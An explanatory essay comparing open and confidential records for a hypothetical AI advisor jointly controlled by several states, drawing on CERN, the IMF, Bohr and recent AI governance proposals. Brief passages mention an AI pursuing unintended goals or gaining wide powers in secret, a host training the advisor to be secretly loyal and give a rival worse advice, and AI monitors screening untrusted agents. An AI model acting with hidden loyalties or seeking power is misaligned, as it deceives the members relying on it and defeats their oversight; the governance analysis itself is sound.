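# Publishing Every Answer of a Jointly Controlled AI Advisor, or Keeping Answers Confidential to the Member Who Asked

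## What a shared advisor is and who could read its answers

A shared advisor is an AI system that several states jointly control and that only answers questions, which it does better than human experts can. Each of these states is a member and has a right to ask it questions. No such institution exists, but researchers and policy groups have drafted plans for international AI projects that could become one. States that carried out such a plan would have to decide who may read the questions and answers.

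Under an open record, every member sees every question and answer, while under confidential consultation only the member that asked sees them. The members could also choose a design between these extremes. Under joint inspection, a common body reads the confidential records without publishing them. Under tiered disclosure, the members write rules for who can read each answer or when it is released.

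### An AI that acts only by answering

The technical literature calls such a system an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A person types a question, the system returns text, and people decide what to do with it. Many AI products of 2026 are agents, which run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so states that wanted an oracle would have to deliberately limit what their system can do.

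One reason to keep the advisor from acting is that an AI that can move money and run code can also do so in pursuit of something its makers never intended. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues for non-agentic AI for this reason. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* describes such a design, called Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates causal theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions, giving calibrated probabilities to guard against overconfidence. This design is close to an oracle, and the hope is that a system without goals will have no reason to deceive anyone.

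The person who asks still has goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom held that whoever questioned a working oracle first would gain immense power. Bengio (2024) explains why in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, with reasoning that applies to states. A superhuman AI answers questions correctly and plans well, so whoever chooses its questions and goals has better science, psychology and planning than other human organisations, and can use that advantage to become stronger still. Bengio expects some leaders to justify such a grab for power by saying they fear an adversary would otherwise make one first.

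He says extreme concentration follows as long as no counteracting power prevents it. Carrying out an answer also takes factories, traders or soldiers, and a small state with a brilliant plan may have too few of them. AI agents narrow that gap, since a member could use its own agents to execute the advisor's plan.

Joint control deals with part of the problem. If every member may question the advisor from the first day, no state has the early monopoly that the 2012 argument depends on. But a single consultation can still create a brief monopoly, or head start, during which only one member has read an answer and can act on it. A member that uses the advisor to gain power over the others without their knowledge engages in secret advantage-seeking. Much of the dispute over open and confidential records is about how to prevent this and what to give up to do so.

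As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An advisor that gives better answers than experts in every field is no longer far-fetched.

### What the plans for joint control provide

Plans for joint control cover ownership, votes and security at length but contain very little about who reads the answers.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) gives the most detail. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and appends a treaty in plain English. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes according to their investment and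 use. In MacAskill's version, the United States holds 52% of the votes and eight other founders share 15%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. All other decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

The list of major decisions doesn't include who may read a member's questions. Unless the members treated that rule as part of a decision to deploy, the United States could set it alone and change it later. The note's safeguards against theft are much more thorough. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all founding states would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. These measures guard against a member that tries to steal the AI, but harmful questions asked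 through a member's ordinary access would not trigger them. MacAskill also wants non-members in good standing to receive a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. If consultations were confidential, no other state could check a member's questions against that commitment.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) describes a different coalition. The memo, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and many other institutions, concerns a partnership of "bridge powers", states with considerable talent and computing power but without the scale of the United States or China. The founders would decide how members use the resulting models. They could license the models, run them through a central body that members can access, release them openly, or mix these methods. The memo assumes licensing for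 illustration.

That choice largely determines who can read what. A member with a licensed copy on its own computers would presumably keep its own query log, a record of who asked what, when, and what the system answered. Its partners would see nothing, even if nobody had decided to keep answers confidential. Only a central service produces a common log for the members to argue over. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state which supplies AI to others could copy the sensitive data its clients exchange with the models and use it for economic or political gain. In a partnership with a central service, the same danger would come from fellow members, or from whichever of them hosted the computers.

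CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a duty to publish under its founding convention. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, likewise treats secrecy in research as the exception. A programme that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its place. Under the blueprint, however, access to the models themselves would narrow in three stages. The institution would at first release its models openly. Once a model became too risky for that, it would license the weights to qualified firms. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and only provide answers as a service.

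A shared advisor belongs to the last stage, so everybody would have to question the most capable model through a central service that keeps a log. That model's answers would also be worth the most to a single reader. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members access to the upper-tier models and restrict partial members to lower-security work. These rules cover who may use a model, but not whether one full member may read what another has typed into it.

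Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, comes closer to the question in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He outlines a civilian project that would first secure its chips and data centres, then work out how to scale AI safely, then build systems far beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits. Countries would get remote access to the most capable AI, perhaps with a cap on use, to solve local and national problems. He also wants the world to be confident that no participating organisation can secretly misuse the technology. It is hard to provide both that access and that confidence unless someone other than the country asking can read its exchanges with the AI. Brundage asks for whistleblowing channels and clear norms on who knows what inside the project, which would help if staff learned of a member's misuse, but his four-step plan has no rule on who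 sees a country's questions.

The comparison with a physics laboratory has a limit. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that a jointly run AI project with staff from all over the world would have to prevent the theft of insights, code and models, a problem that fundamental physics does not have. This risk concerns the model more than its answers. A project could guard its weights closely and still publish everything the model wrote, so the need for security does not by itself favour confidential consultation. If anything, it casts doubt on confidentiality, because a project that could not protect its weights from spies probably could not protect its query log either.

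In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three catastrophic risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He concludes that societies must manage transformative AI as a global public good. His earlier *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* describes a network of non-profit laboratories under international and democratic mandate, which would avoid a single point of failure. Such a network might also mean several logs in several countries, each with a host.

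The term "public good" does not by itself justify publishing the answers. A public library, for example, serves everybody but keeps its borrowers' records private. A wide readership would also affect the first two of Bengio's risks in opposite ways. It would make it harder for a strong state to benefit in secret, but it would put dangerous knowledge within reach of weak actors. Bengio saw the same difficulty in safety research, where sharing some work globally would lower all the risks and sharing other work would raise them. The same is very likely true of the advisor's answers.

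### The choices inside "open" and "confidential"

"Publishing" and "confidential" each cover several decisions that the members could make separately. A full entry in the query log contains the question, the answer, the advisor's reasoning, and the name of the member that asked. A reader who has the answer can act on it. A reader who also has the reasoning can check the answer and may learn a method that works on other problems. The question shows what someone wanted to know, even if the answer stays sealed, and the name shows which government asked.

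All members can read an open record, while a public record is also available to everyone else, including companies, journalists and armed groups. A reader could also be an AI system. In his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests using non-agentic systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted AI agents. A similar monitor could screen members' questions without showing them to another state, though somebody would have to decide what it should reject.

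Each of the four parts can be open to the asker alone, to the members, or to the world, which allows 81 arrangements even before timing is considered. Publication can be immediate or delayed, and the delay determines how long a head start the earlier readers get. The importance of that delay depends on the subject, since a month makes little difference in plant breeding but can be decisive in a currency crisis.

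Some of the 81 would not work well in practice. If the members publish an answer and seal the question, most readers will guess the question. If they remove the asker's name, the wording or the subject may still reveal who asked.

### Three questions from one member

In this invented example, seven states run a shared advisor as a central service. One of them, Member A, asks how to make wheat resist a new blight, how the currency of a rival member would fare under pressure, and where a widely used piece of software is weak.

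An open record suits the wheat question. All seven states get the method on the same day, and A gives up only what it could have earned by selling resistant seed first. Under confidential consultation, A may share the method, sell it, or keep it secret while its neighbours' harvests fail, in which case the blight may well come back across the border. Neither design directly helps farmers outside the consortium, who would need a public record or a member willing to share the method.

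In the currency case, much depends on why A asked. If the record is open, the rival learns of the danger and can build up reserves or change its policy before anyone acts. It also learns that A asked, but it can't tell from the question alone whether A's finance ministry was planning an attack or worrying about its own banks' loans. Five other governments receive the same analysis and could misuse it. If the seven withheld the asker's name, the rival would still be warned but could suspect any of the other six members. Confidentiality would spare A a quarrel if its motive was innocent, but would let it surprise the rival if it was planning an attack. If the rival were outside the consortium, an open record would be worse for it than confidentiality, because seven governments would know its weak points and none would be obliged to tell it.

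The software question is the hardest one for an open record. All seven governments learn of the flaw at the same time, and until the maker fixes it, each can protect its own systems and break into the others'. A public record would let criminals break in too. Under confidential consultation, only the government that asked learns of the flaw from the advisor. It may quietly tell the maker, which is probably the safest outcome available, or keep the flaw for espionage. The other six governments run the same software in their ministries and cannot tell from the advisor's records which it has done. Opening the record after ninety days would help if the maker could finish a repair in that time, but in the currency question the same rule would give A ninety days to attack.

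## The case for an open record

Supporters of an open record argue that some answers are valuable mainly while they stay secret. A plan for weakening a rival's currency is worth most to a state that alone knows of it, and may be worth nothing if the rival reads it at the same time. If every member sees every answer at once, nobody gets a head start, so governments have little reason to ask for such plans. Members can also check on one another, since a finance minister who wonders what a neighbouring government has been asking can look it up.

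Under confidential consultation, that minister has to guess, and supporters of openness think this does harm even when everyone behaves well. An innocent member cannot clear itself, because nobody else may read the records that would prove its innocence. Its neighbours may then ask the advisor how to defend themselves against whatever it might be planning. Those questions would also be secret, which would give the innocent member reason to suspect its neighbours.

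A dispute in cryptography shows how long such suspicion can last. For a standard that dates from 2000, the US National Security Agency supplied the "seed" numbers behind some widely used elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. The numbers were public, but the agency didn't explain where they came from, and some people suspected a deliberate weakness that only the agency could exploit. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he had reproduced the result. An ordinary origin makes a hidden weakness much less plausible.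 An open record that included the advisor's answers but not its reasoning could cause similar doubt.

An open record removes only the advantages that depend on secrecy, however. The state with the most factories or soldiers can still do the most with a shared answer.

### CERN's duty to publish

Supporters of an open record can point to a working treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Article II(1) bars the organisation from military work and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". This amounts to a public record, open to non-members as well as members, although the article sets no deadline for publication.

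Article III obliges members to help exchange scientific and technical information. However, a member may withhold information "in its possession" if it judges that sharing it would harm its security.

The exception covers only what a state already knows, and CERN must still publish its own findings. Under the same rules, a shared advisor would publish every answer. A government could leave secrets out of its question or choose not to ask, but it could not keep the answer confidential. Physicists can accept this because they can study a particle without describing their country's air defences, whereas a defence ministry that wants advice on its radar has to describe the radar.

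In practice, CERN delays publishing some of its work and attaches conditions to its use. CERN's *Policy on the Use of Patents as a Tool for Knowledge Transfer* (2019) explains the rule its staff follow, "patent first, publish after". Nobody can patent an invention that is already public, so before CERN files, even a talk inside the laboratory can rule out a patent if an outsider attends without having signed a confidentiality agreement. Once CERN has filed, the inventors are free to publish. CERN holds that patents fit its mission because a patent is itself a form of publication. A patent does publish the knowledge, but it also lets the owner stop others from using the invention for twenty years. CERN files patents on some technologies because it is considering exclusive licences, under which perhaps only one company may use the invention.

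Members of a shared advisor could copy this arrangement. The state that asked how to protect wheat from a new blight could receive a patent on the method, while every other member read the answer on the same day. The patent would give that state a reason to ask good questions and pay for the follow-up work. But the arrangement only works for answers that a court can protect, which excludes a plan to attack a currency, for example, because nobody can license one.

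CERN also makes allowances for industrial partners. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) bars staff from making a promising technology public until the laboratory has decided how to protect it, and commits CERN to giving inventors a decision on patenting within four weeks. Non-disclosure agreements cover discussions of CERN's know-how. When a company pays for research, CERN keeps the right to publish the scientific results but may accept a reasonable delay. But under the policy, spreading a technology takes priority over earning money from it, and CERN transfers nothing for military applications.

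The longest delays concern data. Under the open data policy of CERN (2020), everyone can read the published papers of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, but the processed data behind them come out later. The collaborations that run the experiments aim to start releasing these data within five years of the end of a data-taking period, may hold some back while they continue their own analyses, and release the full sets only when they close. CERN does not release the complete raw data, which outsiders could hardly use. The delay gives the physicists who built and ran the detectors time to use their own measurements. Even the standard example of openness therefore gives insiders a head start of several years. That delay is workable in particle physics but would be too long in a currency crisis.

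The founders wanted the duty to publish for several reasons. François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped set up the laboratory, recalled in *Origins* (2014) that the military use of physics had brought secrecy and cut research centres off from one another. One of the founders' goals was to restore complete freedom of communication in the field. Time magazine, reporting on an early planning meeting in Paris, mentioned the more practical worry that European scientists were drifting towards the secretive research centres of the United States. An open laboratory might keep them in Europe.

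Openness also made monitoring easier. In Physics Today (2004), the historian John Krige describes how CERN could serve American interests although the United States was not a member. CERN brought Europe's best physicists together in a place without classified work, where visiting Americans could talk to them and quietly judge how capable they and their Soviet colleagues were. Krige calls this informal intelligence gathering, and it needed no inspectors. Supporters of an open record mean roughly the same thing when they say members could check one another.

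### What openness cost CERN's members

CERN's members gave up little by publishing, because the founders had chosen the subject with that in mind. Isidor Rabi, the American physicist whose 1950 proposal to UNESCO started the project, insisted that the laboratory have no nuclear reactor. According to Krige, Rabi expected national interests in atomic power to divide the partners. Governments would support equipment that helped rebuild European physics, provided it did not directly add to any member's industrial or military strength. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) similarly reports that the scientists who planned the laboratory knew nuclear energy was too sensitive to share. They therefore proposed a giant particle accelerator, which had little or no direct military use and which no European country was willing to pay for alone.

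The founders, then, did not persuade states to publish valuable secrets. They picked a field that had few.

A few years later, CERN's leaders proposed a joint study of nuclear fusion with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all studied fusion in secret, largely for weapons, and declassified part of this work in 1958. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archives to reconstruct the debate over the proposal. CERN's director general, Cornelis Bakker, promised that cooperation would not change the policy of being "a completely open institute". The British physicist Patrick Blackett warned that the subject went beyond basic research and could lead to patent problems. Britain was ahead of its European partners in fusion and did not want to share its expertise, and its delegates got the plan reduced to a survey that would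 do no research of its own.

In 1959 members of CERN's leading board advised against entering fusion research, a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain began building its own fusion laboratory at Culham the following year. The study group kept exchanging reports, apparently until 1964, but it never led to a joint laboratory.

Secrecy wasn't the only obstacle. Fusion physics was immature, several members feared that fusion research would take money and staff from CERN's accelerators, and Britain opposed Euratom for wider political reasons. But when fusion became valuable, the member with the most to lose resisted sharing it. That makes the case a better guide to a shared advisor than CERN's work on particles, since the advisor would deal with software flaws, weapons and currencies as well as pure science.

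Supporters of an open record reply that Britain had a lead to protect in 1958, whereas the members of a shared advisor would all question the same system, and none would own its answers beforehand. This is fair as long as no member has a comparable private system of its own. The Human Genome Project is a more direct test of that condition, because it released its data while a private company was racing to sequence the same genome.

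The fusion episode also shows the harm secrecy had done. Hof recounts that when the three leading countries presented their work at a 1958 conference in Geneva, they found they had duplicated much of it, using strikingly similar methods. Their scientists also realised that they had been far too optimistic about a breakthrough. Seven governments that consulted an advisor in secret could easily repeat both mistakes. They might pay for the same answer seven times, and each might overrate what it had learned.

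### Bohr's open world

CERN's founders protected openness by excluding weapons work. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted openness to cover weapons as well. He tried to interest British and American leaders in the idea during the war, and on 9 June 1950 he proposed it publicly in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*.

Bohr held that nations could not cooperate on common problems without free access to all information that mattered for their relations. Governments had reasons for secrecy, but they had to weigh these against the tension that openness would relieve. Bohr concluded that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". Beyond the publication of scientific papers, this would require large technical enterprises, both industrial and military, to be open to international control.

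Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, explained in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr still thought people needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them. But everything that might threaten the security of the world had, in principle, to be open.

Most secrecy rules hide dangerous information and release the rest. Under Bohr's rule, a shared advisor would instead have to show all members a question about breaking into software or attacking a currency, while a state could keep its wheat research to itself. The rule makes sense if the main danger is that one government secretly prepares to harm another, but much less sense if the danger is that more people learn how to cause harm, and a software flaw can involve both dangers.

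Governments did not take up the proposal, which came at a bad time. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Truman had announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War began sixteen days after Bohr's letter. The United States would also have exposed its weapons work to a rival that was catching up, and the Soviet leadership, which ran a closed society, had something to lose too. Oppenheimer wrote that the Communists had a rather disdainful attitude towards revealing the truth.

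The plan would also have been hard to start. Bohr expected openness to create trust, but the first government to open its laboratories would already have needed to trust the other side to do the same.

A shared advisor could avoid much of this. The members would agree on the rule before the system had answered anything, when they had no answers to hide, and a central service could send each answer to all of them at the same time, so nobody would have to go first. The members would still have to trust that the service released everything, and each would have secrets outside the system. Later arms-control agreements are better evidence on whether openness between rivals prevents cheating.

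### Total research transparency

The fullest current proposal for openness in AI is in AI 2040, a July 2026 plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. The plan recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code and documentation, would become public almost immediately. Model weights would stay secret.

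The scheme separates the data centres that develop models from those that only run them for customers. In the development centres, information goes into three databases:

- An opaque internal database holds the weights, the models' internal activations, and some of the training data and settings. No human can view it directly.
- A transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Researchers on site can read it, and anybody outside can request material from it.
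- A transparent public database records all information that enters or leaves the centre, including what researchers do there and what members of the public ask to see.

A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would protect the weights. People would bid for this capacity at auction, and the public would get a free copy of whatever they took out. A terabyte would take more than eleven days to transfer, so a thief would have to smuggle the weights out slowly through a channel that everyone can inspect.

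The drafters mainly argue that openness would improve decisions. Governments have to judge which models and methods are too dangerous, but the experts with the latest information now mostly work for the companies that need regulating. If the evidence is public, academics and rival companies can find mistakes. The drafters also argue that openness makes it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for instance by training an AI to be secretly loyal to them.

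Two of the supporting arguments apply well to a shared advisor. First, a company has little reason to pursue a risky technique if its competitors will see the result at once, and a member has equally little reason to look for a secret advantage in answers that all members read. Second, someone who wants to deceive a small team of auditors can study how the team works, but cannot predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run on a public log. This second argument is weaker if only seven governments can read the log, although they could search it very thoroughly with their own AI systems.

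An open record could also help members detect a secret loyalty in the advisor. If the state that hosts it had trained it to give a rival slightly worse advice, the rival could hardly tell from its own answers alone. With an open record, the rival could compare its answers with those other members got to similar questions.

Openness would also help covert AI projects, since their staff could read the published algorithms. The drafters estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. They estimate about 47% under "filtered transparency", in which researchers work inside a secured site and only redacted reports come out, and about 14% under "algorithmic security", which forbids researchers and auditors to leave the site or send any information out. The drafters call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts.

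If the guesses are roughly right, ordinary secrecy achieves little. Filtering the reports reduces leakage by only twenty percentage points, because researchers go home and remember what they have learned. Confining the researchers reduces it much more. An advisor's answer is also often short enough to remember, and a government that wants to use it has to show it to officials, who go home too. Confidential consultation may therefore hide less than its supporters hope. However, a ministry can restrict an answer to ten people, while an AI laboratory cannot restrict its basic methods to so few, so the 47% figure does not apply directly to confidential consultation.

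The drafters admit other drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could no longer hide the results. Leading companies would also dislike helping competitors catch up, and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose giving rivals information they could use against the country. The main remedy for the leaks is to limit the development of new algorithms. That remedy isn't available for a shared advisor, because its whole purpose is to produce new and useful answers.

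Total research transparency also does not extend to users' ordinary conversations. It would open almost everything about how AIs are made, but would let much everyday use of older models run without any stored record. The proposal supports publishing how the shared advisor was built and trained. It also offers some good arguments for publishing the advisor's answers, but does not propose doing so.

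### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against developing AI in secret. He expected the leaders of a project that reached AGI to hide it for months because they feared a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. During that time, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. If they judged wrongly, an AI with goals of its own could gain wide powers before anyone outside knew it existed, and even if they judged correctly, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

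Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race between developers, and that the best protection was for good people to win it. By 2025 he believed that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse the power that came with winning. He also doubted that secrecy worked against the most important opponents. The Manhattan Project, for example, kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

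If answers were confidential, a member with an excellent spy agency would probably still learn much of what the others asked, but a small member would not. Confidentiality would then hide answers mainly from the group's weakest states, which have the most to fear from the others. An open record would entitle the weakest states to the same information that the strongest could get by spying.

Kokotajlo proposed a compromise that stopped short of publishing everything. The public would learn what the newest systems can do and could criticise the people in charge, but terrorists would not get the weights. Companies would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought people tended to exaggerate this drawback. He said he was not confident in his conclusions.

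He says little about the questions people put to an AI, but he expects insiders to seek its advice on everything from office politics to grand strategy. He thinks a secret project would leave a tiny group to decide, among other things, whether to track who uses the models for what. With a shared advisor, the members would make that decision.

### Publishing questions before the answers

An open record as described so far informs members after the advisor has answered. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an oracle project could publish its questions in advance and put them to a supermajority vote.

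This would help most with the software question. If the members see the question before the advisor describes the flaw, they can refuse it or agree that the advisor should tell only the software's maker. In the currency case, the rival could ask for an explanation before anyone had a plan to attack the currency.

The delay would be a serious problem in an epidemic or a bank run, when a member may need an answer within the hour. The question alone can also do harm, because a government that asks whether its largest bank is about to fail reveals its worry to six others, and they might move their money before the vote.

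Voting also gives the majority power over everyone else. With seven members and a two-thirds rule, a question would need five votes to be approved. Three members could block a question that a fourth urgently needed answered, perhaps because the answer would make the fourth a stronger competitor. Five members could also approve a question about how to put pressure on the other two. Those two would know about the question in advance, which they would not under confidential consultation, but they could not stop it.

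## The case for confidential answers

A government worried that its largest bank will fail can get useful advice only if it tells the advisor which loans have gone bad, how fast depositors are leaving, and how much money the treasury could put in. Under an open record, every other member would receive these facts too, and the withdrawals that followed could ruin a bank that might otherwise have survived.

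Supporters of confidential consultation argue that a government will leave out important facts, or not ask at all, if it knows that rivals will read what it writes. The advisor would then give good advice on less sensitive subjects, such as wheat, but poor advice on the problems that most worry finance ministers.

### Questions that publication spoils

Suppose two members, B and C, are bargaining over B's fishing quota. B's fleet can survive on 40,000 tonnes, and C would concede 60,000 if pressed, so they are haggling over the 20,000 tonnes in between. B asks the advisor for the smallest quota its fleet could survive on. If C can read the answer, it has no reason to offer more than 40,000. Publishing every answer would also expose C's limit if C had asked the advisor about it, but C may have worked out its limit with its own economists.

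A defence ministry that asks how to close a gap in its coastal radar has a similar problem. The repair might take two years, during which everyone who read the question would know where the gap is. Niels Bohr's proposal for openness about military enterprises would arguably cover this question too, although a gap in a country's own defences threatens nobody else.

A member could disguise a textbook problem by asking about an invented country. A bank rescue is harder to disguise, because a plan for an invented bank fits the real one only if the details match, and if they match closely, other finance ministries will recognise the bank.

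### Secrets that belong to other people

Much of the information a government would give the advisor belongs to other people or companies. A question about a cluster of rare cancers may include patients' files, and a question about saving a steelmaker may include the company's costs and its customers' names. The patients and the company gave this information to a hospital or a ministry, and never agreed to share it with six foreign governments, some of which may own competing steelworks.

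Patenting first and publishing afterwards, as CERN does, would not help the steelmaker, because nobody can patent a list of customers and the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. European data protection law restricts sending personal data outside the EU, so a European member might break its own law by entering the cancer question in a record that non-European members can read. Removing names helps protect patients in large groups, but it does little for a country's only steelmaker or for eleven people in one valley who have the same rare disease.

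The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in trouble and advises all its members on their economies. Its *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that members need not supply information so detailed that it discloses the affairs of individuals or corporations. Many governments supply it anyway, and the IMF has safeguards to keep it confidential. The members of a shared advisor could adopt the same rule and keep their record public, but a government that withheld such details couldn't get advice on a particular bank or factory.

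### Why small members may need privacy more

Publishing every answer would expose small members more than large ones. A large state can take delicate questions to its own economists, intelligence analysts and perhaps a private AI system. It can work out its negotiating limits privately and bring only harmless questions to the shared advisor. A small member may have a finance ministry of a few dozen people, none of whom has ever handled a bank run. It may need the shared advisor's help with its hardest problems, and everyone would read the answers.

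Figures on the IMF's country reports fit this argument. Mandel, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy*, found that advanced economies let the IMF publish all 39 of their main reports from 2023, after six days on average. For emerging and developing economies, the average was 16 days. The five members that left at least one report unpublished were Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. Poorer governments may have more to lose if a report unsettles investors, but they may also need longer for translation and approval at home, or dislike an unflattering report.

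The risk of spying, however, favours publication, because weak states' confidential answers are more exposed to it than strong states' are. The fairer design for small members therefore depends on what they fear. A country worried about its neighbour's plans would like to read the neighbour's questions, though a neighbour with a good private system would be unlikely to ask them where others can read them. A country worried about investors or trade negotiations gains more from keeping its own questions confidential, even if one or two intelligence services read them.

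### How the IMF keeps advice private

The IMF is the nearest existing thing to a jointly owned advisor. Almost every state in the world is a member, and its economists regularly visit each one, question its officials and recommend policies. The IMF describes itself as both a trusted advisor and a global economic watchdog, and its rules on disclosure try to serve both roles. Different readers see different parts of the work:

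| Material | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Detailed hypothetical measures that officials discuss informally with staff | IMF staff and management |
| Facts given in confidence that the Executive Board needs for a decision | Staff, management and the Board |
| The staff report on the country | The Board in full; the public if the member consents, without any approved deletions |

The Executive Board's directors represent member countries, so whatever reaches the Board also reaches other governments' representatives. Only the material in the top row resembles confidential consultation. A finance ministry can discuss the possible effects of a devaluation with IMF economists, and the economists need not tell the Board. They must tell the Board once the idea becomes a plan that matters for the IMF's oversight or lending.

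Staff may not negotiate the text of the staff report with the government and, with a few exceptions, may not show it a draft. They should, however, have discussed every major issue with officials beforehand, so that nothing in the report comes as a surprise.

After the report goes to the Board, publication is "voluntary but presumed". The IMF assumes that a government consents unless, before the Board finishes its discussion, the government objects, asks for more time, or makes its consent depend on deletions. A government that asks for more time gets 14 days and can extend this to 28. If it hasn't objected by then, the IMF publishes the report. A government that objects can block publication indefinitely, but the IMF announces that the Board has considered the report and that the government has refused consent.

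Members can opt out of the rule that treats silence as consent, and the IMF then needs their explicit agreement to publish. As of March 2026, Mandel and colleagues listed 27 members that had opted out, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Borrowers are under more pressure to publish, because the head of the IMF will generally not recommend a loan unless the government agrees to publish the accompanying report.

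A government that consents to publication can still ask the IMF to delete two kinds of information, provided it is not already public. The first is information that is highly sensitive for markets, relevant in the near term, and specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. The second is operational details of a planned policy, if disclosing them early would seriously undermine the government's ability to carry out the policy. Political embarrassment alone does not justify a deletion. Borrowing governments can put a few especially sensitive commitments, such as plans for closing banks or intervening in currency markets, in a side letter.

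The IMF also removes some of its own judgements from published reports, whether or not the government agrees. Since 2022 these have included certain results of its debt-risk model, such as the near-term assessment of a government's risk of debt trouble. Because the Board still sees these results, the deletion rules are a precedent for hiding an answer from investors, but a weak one for hiding it from fellow members.

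In practice, governments rarely refuse publication. Mandel and colleagues counted 211 main country reports that the Board considered in 2023. The IMF published 98% of them, on average 14 days after the Board's discussion. It also published all 81 reports that dealt only with lending. About 15% of the published reports contained deletions, or 38% counting the compulsory cuts to debt assessments. The longest delay was 212 days, for a report on Türkiye.

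The 98% shows how many governments accept publication after discussing the most delicate matters in private. Officials know in advance that the report will probably come out, and the IMF tells staff to keep confidential information out of it where they can. The figure doesn't show how many governments would have had the same conversation in public, so supporters of an open record could be wrong to read it as a sign that governments lose little by publishing.

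### What governments told the IMF about candour

For the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), staff received survey replies from 74 of 190 governments, 21 of the Board's 24 directors, and 109 of the 148 mission chiefs who lead the IMF's country teams.

Of the governments, 99% agreed that the rules protect the candour and independence of staff reports, and 71% thought they guard well enough against accidental disclosure. But 48% said political sensitivities may have made reports less candid or watered down their messages. Of the directors, 56% thought governments and staff might speak less frankly when the IMF rejected a request to change a report or the two sides disagreed on particular issues.

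About half of the mission chiefs said that the sensitivity of an issue, or the need to stay on good terms with a government, could keep the people writing a report from being candid. An AI has no working relationship to protect, so these pressures might affect a shared advisor less, unless its trainers taught it to be tactful. Publishing the answers could still make the member asking the question less frank.

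Another of the governments' answers suggests that the timing of publication matters. The IMF opens Board papers in its archives after three years, and 85% of the governments thought opening them sooner would not affect candour.

These surveys probably understate the problem. More than 60% of governments did not reply, and the questions were about reports the IMF had already written, so the answers would not cover problems that finance ministers never raised with the IMF.

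The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office looked at the relationship more broadly in *The Role of the IMF as Trusted Advisor* (2013), using interviews, surveys and staff documents up to 2012. Its chapter of main findings, *Is the Fund a Trusted Advisor?*, reports that relations had improved. Even officials who had been highly critical in interviews for a 2008 review were no longer so negative, and more than 85% of mission chiefs thought the IMF had become more open. But mission chiefs are IMF employees and have an interest in thinking so. The evaluators found the most scepticism in Asia, Latin America and the large emerging markets. They recommended that the IMF apply its transparency policy in ways that would do less damage to its role as an advisor.

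The IMF's *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* called the report's tone "unduly negative in places", given that a large majority of governments held positive views. The Independent Evaluation Office replied in its *IEO Comments on MD and Staff Responses* that the trade-off between watchdog and trusted advisor was central to its work, and that trust makes governments more willing to accept the IMF's advice.

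The IMF is a limited comparison for a shared AI advisor because it also lends money, sets conditions and judges whether countries meet their obligations. Officials who are reluctant to confide in the IMF may distrust it because of any of these roles. A system that only answers questions would lack these powers, so governments might confide in it more easily.

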